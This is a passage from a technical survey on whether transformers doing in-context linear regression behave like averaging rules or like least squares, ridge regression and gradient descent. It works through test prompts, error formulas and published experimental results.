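$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_i \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, y_{\max} = y_{\max}$$

and the same argument with the smallest output gives a lower limit. An averaging prediction can therefore never leave the range of the outputs in the prompt. In the example that range runs from 1 to 2, so every average misses the correct answer, $-1$, by at least 2. This holds for any measure of similarity and any number of neighbours, even if the weights depend on the outputs.

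The limit explains how the two families behave far from the examples. Shalizi notes that a typical kernel smoother's prediction there tends towards the output of the nearest example, while a regression line continues towards plus or minus infinity.

On ordinary prompts, the correct answer is usually inside the range of the prompt's outputs. Suppose that the prompt's inputs and the query are drawn independently from the same distribution, as in training, and that there is no noise. For any given $w$, the query's correct output is then one more draw from the distribution of the prompt's outputs. Each of the $n + 1$ draws is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the correct output lies outside the range with probability $2/(n+1)$. This is 67% with two examples, 18% with ten and about 5% with forty. Never leaving the range therefore doesn't by itself prevent a rule from having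 a low average error on long prompts.

Two modifications loosen the limit. The first puts some of the attention on a position with a value of zero, which widens the range to include zero. In the example, the range would then be 0 to 2, which still excludes $-1$. The second adds a copy of each example with the signs of both input and output reversed. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that certain trained softmax models in effect add one kernel smoother on the original examples to another on the sign-reversed copies. The weights on the original outputs can then be negative, so the combination is no longer an average of those outputs.

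### When ridge regression is the best predictor

In the example, ridge regression does worse than least squares because the outputs contain no noise. With noise, a large negative label weight has a cost. Suppose that the components of $w$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and that each output in the prompt carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of any rule with label weights $a_i$, relative to the noiseless answer, is then

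$$\Big\lVert \sum_i a_i x_i - x_q \Big\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of the inputs is from the query. The second is the error that noise adds through the weights. Least squares minimises only the first term, while ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ minimises the total. The table gives the expected errors for the two inputs and the query in the example, averaged over all possible vectors $w$.

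| Rule | No noise | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 2 |
| Mean of both outputs | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Averaging estimator | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Least squares | 0 | 2 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 |

With this much noise, least squares is no better than copying the nearest output, and both are worse than always predicting zero.

So far this shows only that ridge regression is the best rule of the form $\sum a_i y_i$. If the components of $w$ and the noise are also normally distributed, no rule of any form has a smaller expected squared error. The argument is Bayesian. Before the prompt, the probability of a vector $w$ is proportional to $e^{-\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\tau^2}$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of its components. The examples multiply this by $e^{-\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. Taking the negative logarithm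 of the product and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, so the ridge estimate is the most probable vector. It is also the mean, because the resulting distribution is normal, and predicting from the mean minimises the expected squared error. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* notes that this best predictor becomes least squares as the noise goes to zero.

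Which rule predicts best depends on the distribution of $w$. If most components are zero, a rule that fits only a few nonzero components can do better than ridge regression. If training used only a short list of weight vectors, the best predictor is a weighted average of those vectors' predictions. A transformer that matches ridge regression has therefore matched the best rule for one kind of training data, and may behave differently after training on another.

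### When the rules agree

The regression rules are hard to tell apart on some prompts, depending on how widely the inputs spread in each direction. Without noise, each rule recovers a fixed share of $w$ along each of a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$. The share depends on $s$, the mean squared length of the inputs along that direction.

| Rule | Share of $w$ recovered |
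|---|---|
| Averaging estimator | $s$ |
| $t$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from zero | $1 - (1 - \eta s)^t$ |
| Ridge regression | $s / (s + \lambda/n)$ |
| Least squares | 1 if $s > 0$, otherwise 0 |

In the two-example prompt, $s$ is about 1.31 in one direction and 0.19 in the other, so the averaging estimator overestimates the first component of $w$ by 31% and recovers only 19% of the second. Most of the true vector lies in the second direction, so the estimator does badly and gradient descent needs many steps.

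Ridge regression and gradient descent both recover more of the linear function in directions where the inputs spread widely. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) describes "striking similarities" between the successive estimates of gradient descent and those of ridge regression as its penalty shrinks. In the example, two gradient steps and ridge regression with penalty 1 both predict 0. For a query of $(1, 0)$, their predictions would differ only slightly, at 1.25 and 1 respectively.

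If the inputs are orthonormal (each has length one and is perpendicular to the others), $s$ is $1/n$ in every direction they cover, and all the regression rules give the same estimate up to a constant factor. Ridge regression divides the least-squares estimate by $1 + \lambda$, and the averaging estimator divides it by $n$. With the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the averaging estimator and ridge regression with penalty 1 agree on every query, and a single gradient step of size 2 gives exactly the least-squares estimate. A transformer trained on such prompts could learn the constant, and its predictions would then be the same whichever regression rule it used. Nearest-neighbour averaging still gives different predictions. For the same $w = (2, -1)$ and a query of $(3, 1)$, the correct output is 5, but the nearest neighbour gives 2.

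The regression rules also converge when there are many examples. If the coordinates come from the standard normal distribution, $s$ approaches 1 in every direction as the prompt grows, and the averaging estimator approaches $w$. But it does so slowly. Without noise, its expected normalised squared error is

$$\frac{d + 1}{n}$$

In twenty dimensions, the averaging estimator's error is about 0.53 with forty examples, while least squares has no error from the twentieth example on. With fewer than 21 examples, the averaging estimator is worse than always predicting zero. Choosing the best step size for each prompt length reduces the error of a single gradient step to $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, or about 0.34 with forty examples. The averaging estimator would need 2,100 examples to reach an error of 0.01, so it is easy to distinguish from least squares on prompts of ordinary length.

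Local averages need far more examples than the averaging estimator to reduce error by the same factor. Near the edge of the data, most of a query's neighbours lie on one side of it, so their average is systematically wrong, and Zuo and colleagues note that this bias grows in high dimensions. For inputs in a bounded region and functions that are steep enough at its edge, they prove that the squared error of even the best-tuned kernel smoother falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$. At that rate, reducing the squared error tenfold in twenty dimensions takes about 46 million times as many examples, compared with ten times as many for the averaging estimator.

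## Prompts that tell the mechanisms apart

On a linear function, the error of an averaging rule depends only on where its examples lie relative to the query. Its label weights $a_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, so $m = \sum_i a_i x_i$ is a weighted mean of the inputs. The prediction is $w \cdot m$, the exact value of the function at $m$, when the task is to find its value at $x_q$. Without noise, the general formula for the expected squared error of a rule with label weights then reduces to

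$$\lVert m - x_q \rVert^2$$

An average is therefore exact when $m$ equals the query. The inputs 2 and 4 have mean 3, so averaging the outputs of (2, 4) and (4, 8) gave the correct answer for the query 3.

Suppose first that a rule picks $k$ examples at random and averages their outputs. With all inputs from the standard normal distribution, each coordinate of $m$ has variance $1/k$ and each coordinate of the query has variance 1. The expected normalised squared error is then

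$$1 + \frac{1}{k}$$

This is 2 for one example and 1.33 for three. It never falls below 1, the score for always predicting zero, so any benefit of averaging must come from choosing examples near the query.

### Why the benefit shrinks with dimension

The table gives approximate errors for prompts with forty examples.

| Choice of examples | One example | Mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random, any number of dimensions | 2 | 1.33 |
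| Nearest, 20 dimensions | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Nearest, 8 dimensions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Nearest, 1 dimension | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In twenty dimensions, copying the output of the nearest example is about as inaccurate as always predicting zero. Averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples is more accurate because the examples' deviations from the query partly cancel.

The squared distance between two random inputs is a sum of $d$ independent terms, one per coordinate. Its mean is $2d$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8d}$, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 141% in one dimension and 32% in twenty. To be very close to the query, an example would have to match it on many coordinates, and in twenty dimensions none of forty examples does. The nearest typically has a squared distance of about 20, compared with an average of 40.

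With one input variable, the problem is the opposite. Forty examples cover most of the range so densely that averaging neighbours and fitting a line both give nearly correct predictions. An intercept does not change the averaging error, because weights that sum to one reproduce any constant. Naim and colleagues used functions of the form $ax + b$ and prompts of 41 points, and report an error of 0.03 for 3-NN, compared with 2.19 for always predicting zero.

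Well over half of the one-variable error in the table comes from the one query in twenty that lies beyond $\pm 2$, where most of a query's neighbours are on one side of it. In a test on random prompts, the rules agree on most queries, and averaging almost removes their disagreement on the few others. Choosing prompts on which the rules disagree is more efficient.

### One prompt, changed in eight ways

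Consider a hidden weight vector $w = (2, -1, w_3)$ and four prompt examples:

- $x_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ with the output 2,
- $x_2 = (1, 1, 0)$ with the output 1,
- $x_3 = (1, -1, 0)$ with the output 3,
- $x_4 = (0, 2, 0)$ with the output $-2$.

The third coordinate of every input is zero, so the examples contain no information about $w_3$. The query is $(1, 0.6, 0)$, and the correct output is 1.4. The table compares nearest-neighbour averaging, a kernel smoother based on squared distance with a scale of 1, and least squares without an intercept.

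| Change to the prompt | 1-NN | 3-NN | Smoother | Least squares | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Query far from all examples: (4, −4, 0) | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Query orthogonal to all examples: (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 0 | $w_3$ |
| Query equal to $x_3$ | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Query tripled: (3, 1.8, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Query negated: (−1, −0.6, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
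| 10 added to every output | 11 | 12 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| Every output tripled | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Output of $x_4$ raised from −2 to 8 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.4 | – |

On the unchanged prompt, the smoother and least squares agree to within 0.02. Moving the query far away makes their predictions differ, because the smoother's average cannot exceed the largest output, 3, but least squares can.

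Tripling or negating the query has the advantage that the experimenter doesn't need to know the hidden function, only to compare the model's new prediction with its old one. Least squares predicts $\hat{w} \cdot x_q$, so its prediction triples when the query is tripled and changes sign when the query is negated. The averaging rules use different neighbours when the query changes, and their predictions for the negated query here are all positive.

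In a continuous version of this test, Garg and colleagues kept the examples fixed, moved the query along a random line through the origin and plotted the model's predictions. Least squares gives a straight line, $k$-NN gives a staircase, and a smoother gives a curve that levels off at both ends.

These changes to the query distinguish averaging nearby outputs from fitting a linear function, but they don't distinguish one regression rule from another. The predictions of ridge regression, the averaging estimator and gradient descent also triple and change sign. A query that repeats a prompt example can distinguish some of these rules. Least squares and 1-NN both reproduce the example's output of 3, while ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts 2.4. 3-NN averages in two other outputs and predicts 2.

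We can measure the label weights by changing the outputs. If a rule has the form $\sum_i a_i y_i$, adding a constant $c$ to every output changes the prediction by $c$ times the sum of the weights, and raising a single output by $\delta$ changes it by $\delta a_i$. In the table, adding 10 to every output raises every average by 10 but raises the least-squares prediction by 12, because the least-squares weights for this query sum to 1.2. Adding a constant does not distinguish averaging from least squares in models trained on functions with an intercept, because the weights of least squares with an intercept also sum to one, so it too would predict 11.4.

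The most distant example, $x_4$, has zero weight in 1-NN and 3-NN, a weight of 0.03 in the smoother, and a weight of 0.2 in least squares. Negating the query changes the least-squares weight to $-0.2$, so raising the output of $x_4$ by 10 then lowers the least-squares prediction by 2. No smoother with a learned similarity can produce this decrease.

Tripling every output in the prompt triples every rule's prediction, so it can't tell the rules apart. It is still a useful check, because a model whose prediction does not triple follows none of these rules on the altered prompt.

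### The same tests in twenty dimensions

Garg and colleagues applied several of these changes to random prompts in twenty dimensions. The error formula gives the score that averaging would get under each change.

When the query $x_q$ is orthogonal to all the examples, it is orthogonal to their weighted mean $m$, so the squared distance between $m$ and $x_q$ is $\lVert m \rVert^2 + \lVert x_q \rVert^2$. Averaging three random examples gives a normalised error of about 1.33. Choosing the nearest three lowers the error somewhat, because the nearest inputs are then the shortest ones. With nineteen examples, the most that allow an orthogonal query in twenty dimensions, 3-NN has an error of about 1.2. Least squares predicts zero, so its error is 1.

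The error is not a very sensitive measure on these prompts. The plain mean of all nineteen outputs scores 1.05, almost the same as least squares. A model that output zero for any query that did not resemble its examples would also score 1. The test is therefore better at excluding 3-NN than at confirming least squares.

A query that matches one of the forty example inputs gives a clearer result. Least squares and 1-NN have no error, but 3-NN averages the matching output with two others. Its error would be 0.67 if those two examples were random, but it is about 0.3 because they are the next nearest.

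In another test, every example has the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates, and the query has an independent random pattern. In two dimensions this would put all the examples in one quadrant and the query usually in another. The examples now lie to one side of the origin, so their mean does not approach zero as their number grows. The error of averaging $k$ random examples is

$$1 + \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\right)$$

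which is about 1.76 for three examples and stays above 1.63 for any number. Choosing near neighbours again lowers it. Least squares is unaffected if there are at least twenty examples, since these still determine $w$.

### Measures of agreement

The error against the true function is the simplest measure, but it does not compare the model with a rule directly, because two predictors can have the same error and make different predictions. On prompts with forty examples in twenty dimensions, 1-NN and a predictor that always outputs zero both have an error of about 1, but the mean squared difference between their predictions, divided by $d$, is about 0.8.

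*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* measures this gap by giving the same random prompts to the model and to a textbook rule, then averaging the squared difference between their outputs. This measure, the squared prediction difference, doesn't use the true function. It matters most when a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, because every rule then makes errors and the measure shows whether the model makes the same ones as least squares.

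When a model is almost perfect and 3-NN is not, their errors are enough to tell them apart. The root-mean-square difference between two predictors' outputs is at least the difference between their root-mean-square errors. If a model has a mean squared error of 0.001 and 3-NN has a mean squared error of 0.7 on the same prompts, the mean squared difference between their predictions must be at least 0.6.

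The same paper also compares implied weights, which are the weights the model behaves as if it had estimated. For a fixed prompt, the researchers fit a linear function to the model's predictions for many new queries, then measure the squared distance between its coefficients and a rule's weight vector. If a predictor is not linear, this measure uses only the linear function that best fits its predictions. In one dimension with forty examples, the line that best fits the 1-NN step function has almost the correct slope, so the measure would barely distinguish 1-NN from least squares.

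Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compare two predictors by the cosine of the angle between their implied weight vectors. The cosine ignores length, so two rules get a perfect score even if one's estimates, and therefore its predictions, are always half the other's. Fu and colleagues also take the cosine between the two predictors' errors, listed by prompt length. Without noise, least squares has no error once there are as many examples as dimensions, so this score mainly reflects predictions made from fewer examples.

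A fourth measure is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which describes how fast the prediction changes as each coordinate of the query changes. For a regression rule, the gradient is the estimated weight vector $\hat{w}$. For $k$-NN, it is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the query usually leaves the set of neighbours unchanged. Where the set changes, the prediction jumps and has no gradient.

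A smoother's gradient is not zero. With squared distance and a scale $\beta$, differentiating the softmax weights gives

$$\nabla \hat{y} = 2\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(x_i - m)\,y_i = 2\beta\, C\, w, \qquad C = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(x_i - m)(x_i - m)^\top$$

where $C$ is the weighted covariance of the inputs. In the four-example prompt, the smoother and least squares both predict 1.4 for the unchanged query. But the smoother's gradient is about $(0.2, -1.0, 0)$ and that of least squares is $(2, -1, 0)$. The gradient can thus separate two rules at a query where their predictions are the same.

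On long prompts, an experimenter has to check the length of the gradient as well as its direction to exclude a smoother with a very small $\beta$. Such a smoother weights the examples almost equally, so for standard normal inputs $C$ approaches the identity matrix as the number of examples grows. The gradient then points almost exactly along $w$, even though the smoother predicts nearly the same value for every query. In twenty dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and $w$ would be about 0.8 with forty examples and 0.97 with four hundred.

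Garg and colleagues compared only the directions of the gradient and $w$. Von Oswald and colleagues reported the cosine and the distance between the gradients of their model and those of gradient descent, as well as the difference in predictions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) applies the cosine to classification, where there is one gradient for each class. It also plots several quantities, including the loss and the probability of the correct class, for each of 512 prompts, which can reveal disagreements that an average over prompts would hide.

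| Measure | Needs the true function? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | Different predictions can have equal errors |
| Squared prediction difference | No | Small on prompts where the rules agree |
| Difference of implied weights | No | Ignores any part of the prediction that is not linear |
| Gradient with respect to the query | No | Describes only small changes around one query |

### How a test can mislead

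A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined evidence that in-context learning in language models resembles training on the same examples by gradient descent. One score compared the directions in which the two procedures change the outputs of the attention layers. On four of five datasets, models with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored at least as high as trained ones. An earlier version rescaled the output vectors to the same length before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, if large enough, would get a similarity of 0.25 on this version. Regression studies should likewise report how well rival rules, including always predicting zero, match the model on the same prompts.

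Even if a model's predictions match an algorithm's perfectly, the model may be using a different mechanism, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights of a trained layer with those of a hand-built one. Fu and colleagues give the example of gradient descent and Newton's method, which both converge to least squares. Newton's method gets there in far fewer steps by approximating the inverse matrix, but the final predictions are the same on every prompt, so only the intermediate steps distinguish the two.

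Unusual prompts carry a different risk, since a model may fail on inputs unlike its training data. Naim and colleagues found that their models never predict beyond certain boundary values set by the training range. On very large queries, the predictions of such a model level off, as an average would. But an average cannot exceed the largest output in the prompt, so its ceiling changes from prompt to prompt, whereas a boundary value is the same for all prompts.

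An experimenter can avoid this problem by shrinking the example inputs instead of enlarging the query. Suppose the function is $y = x$, the example inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the query is 2. Each number is ordinary for a model trained on standard normal inputs, although the combination is rare. The correct answer is 2, which is four times the largest possible average of the example outputs.

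A transformer's failure on large inputs doesn't rule out gradient descent either. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned gradient descent's step size for inputs between $-1$ and 1, and its error rose quickly on inputs from a wider range. Tripling the inputs multiplies their mean squared length $s$ in every direction by nine. Once $\eta s$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots so far that the error grows. A transformer that had learned gradient descent with a fixed step size should fail on such prompts too, so its error should be compared with that of gradient descent at the same step size.

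The choice of prompts can also affect how similar two predictors appear. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports experiments that altered a few prompt inputs to force a chosen wrong prediction. The transformer's predictions stayed much closer to those of least squares when the alterations targeted least squares than when they targeted the transformer. Neither set of prompts gives a general measure of how closely the two predictors agree.

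The model matters as well as the prompt. Many results on gradient descent come from transformers with simplified attention. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) calls it unclear whether they carry over to standard transformers, because the architecture differs and training may not find an algorithm that the architecture can express.

A model that does not match 3-NN may still be averaging the examples with other weights. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* also tests a version of 3-NN that weights the three neighbours by inverse squared distance. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* proves that if all the training functions depend only on the same few directions of the input, the best softmax head compares inputs only along those directions. Averaging then works as if the problem had fewer dimensions, and its error can be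 much lower than that of 3-NN on the original inputs.

When $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction, there are no irrelevant directions to ignore, and the error formula sets a minimum error for all these versions. Weights that depend only on the inputs can place $m$ anywhere in the convex hull of the examples (the smallest convex region that contains them), but not outside it. The minimum error is therefore the squared distance from the query to this region. With forty examples in twenty dimensions, that is roughly half the error of always predicting zero. A model whose normalised error on such prompts is well below 0.5 is not using any smoother of this kind, however it measures similarity.

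In one dimension, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest input to the largest. With forty examples, this interval contains the query 95% of the time, and whenever it does, some set of averaging weights gives exactly the right answer. Low error on random one-variable prompts therefore doesn't rule out averaging with a learned similarity, so the decisive test is to use queries outside the interval.

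## Tests on linear functions of eight and twenty variables

In twenty dimensions, ordinary random prompts are enough to distinguish averaging from least squares, because the query almost always lies outside the convex hull of the examples. Garg and colleagues tested their trained 12-layer transformer on 1,280 new prompts of this kind. Its normalised squared error was 0.02 with twenty examples and 0.0006 with forty. An error of 0.0006 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.11 on outputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Least squares has no error with twenty or more examples. For 3-NN, the nearest-neighbour rule in their comparison, the error formula gives about 0.7 with forty examples, more than a thousand times the transformer's error.

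The model also did about as well as least squares on prompts with fewer than twenty examples, where no rule can be exact. When a prompt contains a single example, every averaging rule has to copy that example's output, which gives an error of 2. Least squares has an error of 0.95, because one example determines $w$ along only one of twenty directions.

The model can't be reaching this accuracy by recalling weight vectors from training, since even the best match among the 32 million used would give an error of about 0.2.

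### A limit that covers every average

Garg and colleagues tested only one averaging rule, which used $k = 3$ and plain distance between inputs. But the measured errors are low enough to also rule out averages that use another $k$ or a learned similarity.

If the label weights depend only on the inputs, the lowest possible error with forty examples is roughly 0.5, which is the squared distance from the query to the convex hull of the example inputs. The model's error is several hundred times smaller.

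If the weights may also depend on the outputs, the only constraint is that the prediction stays within the range of the prompt's outputs. The best such average is exact whenever the correct output lies inside the range, and otherwise predicts the nearer end of it. For standard normal inputs, its expected normalised error is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g^2\right]$$

where $g$ is the gap between the largest and second-largest of $n + 1$ standard normal numbers. This is about 0.035 with twenty examples and 0.014 with forty. The model's errors are 0.02 and 0.0006. With twenty examples the margin is modest, but with forty the model is more than twenty times as accurate as the best conceivable average. Adding a position with a value of zero would hardly help the average, because forty outputs almost always include both positive and negative numbers.

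These figures rule out the first four versions of the averaging claim, from $k$-NN to the smoother that adapts to the prompt, for this model on ordinary prompts. Fuzzy pattern completion is still possible because it lets a model adjust the output it has retrieved.

### Moving the query

When Garg and colleagues moved the query along a line through the origin, the model's predictions closely followed the true linear function for prompts with twenty or forty examples. With ten, they followed the linear function given by the projection of $w$ onto the space spanned by the examples, which is the best estimate available. Both results held provided the query was not much longer than a typical training input.

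In a related test, they multiplied the query by a constant and left the examples unchanged. The error grew little when they enlarged the query by up to a factor of two or shrank it by up to a factor of sixteen, and it rose slowly beyond that. Averaging would do poorly on the doubled query because the correct output often lies outside the range of the prompt's outputs. Even the best average of forty outputs would have an error above 0.5.

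The gradient of the prediction gives similar evidence about small changes in the query. For 1,280 random prompts, Garg and colleagues computed the cosine between this gradient and the projected $w$. The two aligned almost perfectly at every prompt length. This rules out $k$-NN for any $k$, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also rules out a very flat smoother, whose gradient would have a cosine of only about 0.8 with $w$ at forty examples.

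### Changing where the examples lie

The next tests use prompts that training did not include. The table gives the model's normalised error where Garg and colleagues report a number.

| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| All examples in one orthant | – | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| All inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 | 0.0014 | 0.00057 |
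| Query equal to one of the examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

In the orthant test, all the examples share the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates. Garg and colleagues conclude from this test that the model does not rely on "some variant of nearest neighbor search", because if it did, its error would be much larger, like that of 3-NN.

Their conclusion holds for any average of the example outputs. Because the examples lie to one side of the origin, their outputs cluster around a value that is usually not zero. About a third of the time, the correct output for the query falls outside the range of these outputs, where no average can match it. The best possible average of the forty outputs would have an error of about 0.25, roughly sixty times the model's 0.004. The model's error is about seven times higher than on ordinary prompts, so the change did affect it.

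In the subspace test, all inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, so ten examples determine everything that matters for the query. The matrix $X^\top X$ then has no inverse, however many examples the prompt contains, so a procedure that relied on inverting it would fail. The model's error still fell to 0.0014 at twenty examples. Garg and colleagues infer that the model handles linearly dependent inputs correctly, and they stress that training prompts of this length had no such dependence.

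Early training did include linearly dependent inputs, although only in subspaces along the coordinate axes. For about the first 30,000 steps, some coordinates of the inputs were always zero, and prompts contained about twice as many examples as nonzero coordinates. These simplified prompts probably matter little, because a model trained without them gave similar results on most of the altered prompts.

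When the query equals one of the examples, the model reproduces that example's output almost exactly. This rules out 3-NN, which would have an error of about 0.3 with forty examples. It does not rule out 1-NN or a very sharp smoother, but those fail on ordinary prompts.

For queries orthogonal to all the examples, the model's error was close to 1, like that of least squares. A plain mean of the example outputs has almost the same error, so this result is little evidence against the idea that the model takes a plain mean.

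### Skewed inputs

The model did worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Garg and colleagues chose twenty perpendicular directions at random and made the variance along the $i$-th proportional to $1/i^2$, so the first direction accounts for 63% of the total variance and the first three for 85%. The model matched least squares up to ten examples. After that its error levelled off, while least squares kept improving until it was exact at twenty.

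Nearest-neighbour averaging works better on such inputs, because a neighbour that matches the query in two or three directions is already close to it. In most cases, the model's error was still less than half that of the nearest-neighbour rule. This is evidence against 3-NN, but on its own it would not rule out a better-tuned average.

The plateau could have at least two causes. First, ridge regression and a limited number of gradient steps both recover little of $w$ in directions where the inputs hardly vary, so a model that computed something similar would also stop improving. Second, the inputs differ from those in training, extending about 3.5 times as far along the main direction.

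Training on skewed inputs appears to help. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) describes a three-layer transformer trained on noisy linear functions of twenty variables, with input variances proportional to $1/i^4$. As the number of training functions grew, the transformer's error approached that of ridge regression, the best predictor for this task. But one direction carries over 90% of the input variance in that experiment, so the task resembles a one-variable problem, on which averaging the nearest examples would also do fairly well.

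### Rescaled inputs and weights

Garg and colleagues also multiplied either the hidden weight vector or all the inputs, including the query, by a constant. The table gives the errors with forty examples. The second column gives the score for always predicting zero, which changes with the size of the correct outputs.

| Factor | Always zero | Model, weight vector rescaled | Model, inputs rescaled |
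|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Rescaling $w$ changes the outputs in the prompt but not the inputs. If a rule predicts a weighted sum of those outputs, with weights that depend only on the inputs, its squared error therefore scales with the square of the factor. The model follows this pattern only approximately. Tripling $w$ should raise its error from 0.0006 to 0.0054, but the error rises to 0.0278, which is still only 0.3% of the error from always predicting zero.

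Rescaling the inputs causes much larger errors. Multiplying all inputs and the query by the same factor does not change the label weights of least squares. It does not change those of $k$-NN either, because the distances keep the same ranking. The relative error of both rules should therefore stay the same. But when the inputs shrink to a third, the model's error is 0.30. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.11, 3-NN about 0.08, and copying a random example about 0.22.

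On these shrunken prompts, the model does not compute least squares. Its predictions can't match those of 3-NN either, because the two methods' errors are too far apart. The model predicts well when only the query is shrunk, so its poor predictions here must come from the size of the example inputs. Whatever procedure it has learned depends on a scale set in training.

### Noisy outputs

Another test added random noise to the outputs in the prompt. The noise had variance 1, about a twentieth of the variance of the outputs themselves, and the model had been trained without noise. The model's error stayed close to that of least squares except near twenty examples. Both errors fell, rose to a peak when there were about as many examples as dimensions, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

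The peak is strong evidence against averaging. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2 \sum_i a_i^2$ to the expected squared error of a rule whose label weights depend only on the inputs. When about twenty examples barely determine twenty unknowns, least squares needs large positive and negative weights to fit them all. With more than 21 examples, the noise adds on average

$$\frac{1}{n - 21}$$

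to its normalised error. This is 1 with 22 examples, 0.25 with 25 and about 0.05 with forty. The weights of an average are non-negative and sum to one, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 1. Noise can therefore add at most 0.05 to the normalised error of any smoother, and has no way of producing a peak.

Ridge regression with the correct penalty would not have a pronounced peak either. Garg and colleagues note that nothing in training without noise would lead a model to learn that penalty.

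### Size and dimension

These results come mainly from one size of model and one number of variables. Garg and colleagues also trained models with three and six layers, and used functions of ten to fifty variables. Larger models were generally more accurate, including on most of the altered prompts, although size made no clear difference when the inputs were rescaled. With thirty variables or more, the results on skewed inputs and on examples confined to one orthant varied a lot between models that differed only in their random starting weights, so the evidence from those two tests is firmest for twenty variables or fewer.

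### Comparing predictions in eight dimensions

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* compares predictions directly, including on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The researchers trained transformers of various sizes on noiseless linear functions of eight variables and used the most accurate one, which had 16 layers with four heads each. They then gave the same prompts to the model and to a set of textbook rules:

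- the mean output of the three nearest examples,
- the same mean weighted by inverse squared distance,
- one step of gradient descent on all the examples,
- one pass of gradient descent that takes a step for each example in turn,
- ridge regression,
- least squares.

The model's predictions closely matched those of least squares. The squared difference between them, divided by the number of dimensions, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other rules matched the model considerably less well, and the two nearest-neighbour rules were among the worst. Results were similar for the model's implied weights.

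Even with fewer than eight examples, when many linear functions fit the prompt, the model's predictions consistently followed the function with the smallest weight vector, which is the one least squares gives.

Weighting the neighbours by distance does little to make the averaging account more plausible. In eight dimensions, the three nearest of forty examples usually lie at similar distances from the query, so each gets roughly a third of the weight. The weighted and unweighted averages both have an error of around 0.4 by the error formula. Since least squares is exact on these prompts, this is also their squared difference from the least-squares prediction.

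The study tests no other value of $k$ and no learned similarity measure, but the limit on averages applies to these cases too. The best possible average of forty outputs differs from the correct answer by 0.014, and the difference is larger with eight to thirty-nine examples. Therefore, no average of the outputs, even one with weights that depend on those outputs, can have a squared difference of less than 0.01 from least squares.

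### When noise is part of training

The same researchers then trained models on prompts with noisy outputs. They tried different values for the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$, and the variance of the components of $w$, $\tau^2$. For each combination, they found the penalty that brought ridge regression's predictions closest to the model's on prompts with fewer than eight examples. The best-fitting penalty was always $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the value that follows from Bayesian statistics.

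This result and the double-descent peak show that a model's handling of noise depends on its training. A model trained without noise fits noisy outputs too closely, whereas one trained with noise applies the penalty suited to the noise in its training data. A kernel smoother can also reduce the effect of noise by spreading its weight over more examples. But that pulls predictions towards the mean of the prompt's outputs, while ridge regression shrinks the estimate of $w$ towards zero.

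Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested whether the agreement extends to training data for which ridge regression is not the best rule. They used functions of ten variables and a 12-layer transformer. The first component of $w$ was $3$ in half of the training prompts and $-3$ in the other half. The other nine components came from the standard normal distribution.

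The best predictor for this mixture estimates $w$ twice, once assuming that the first component is 3 and once assuming that it is $-3$. It then averages the two estimates, weighting each by how well its assumption fits the prompt. Before the first example, both weights are one half, so the estimate of the first component is 0. As examples accumulate, the weight shifts to the estimate based on the correct assumption.

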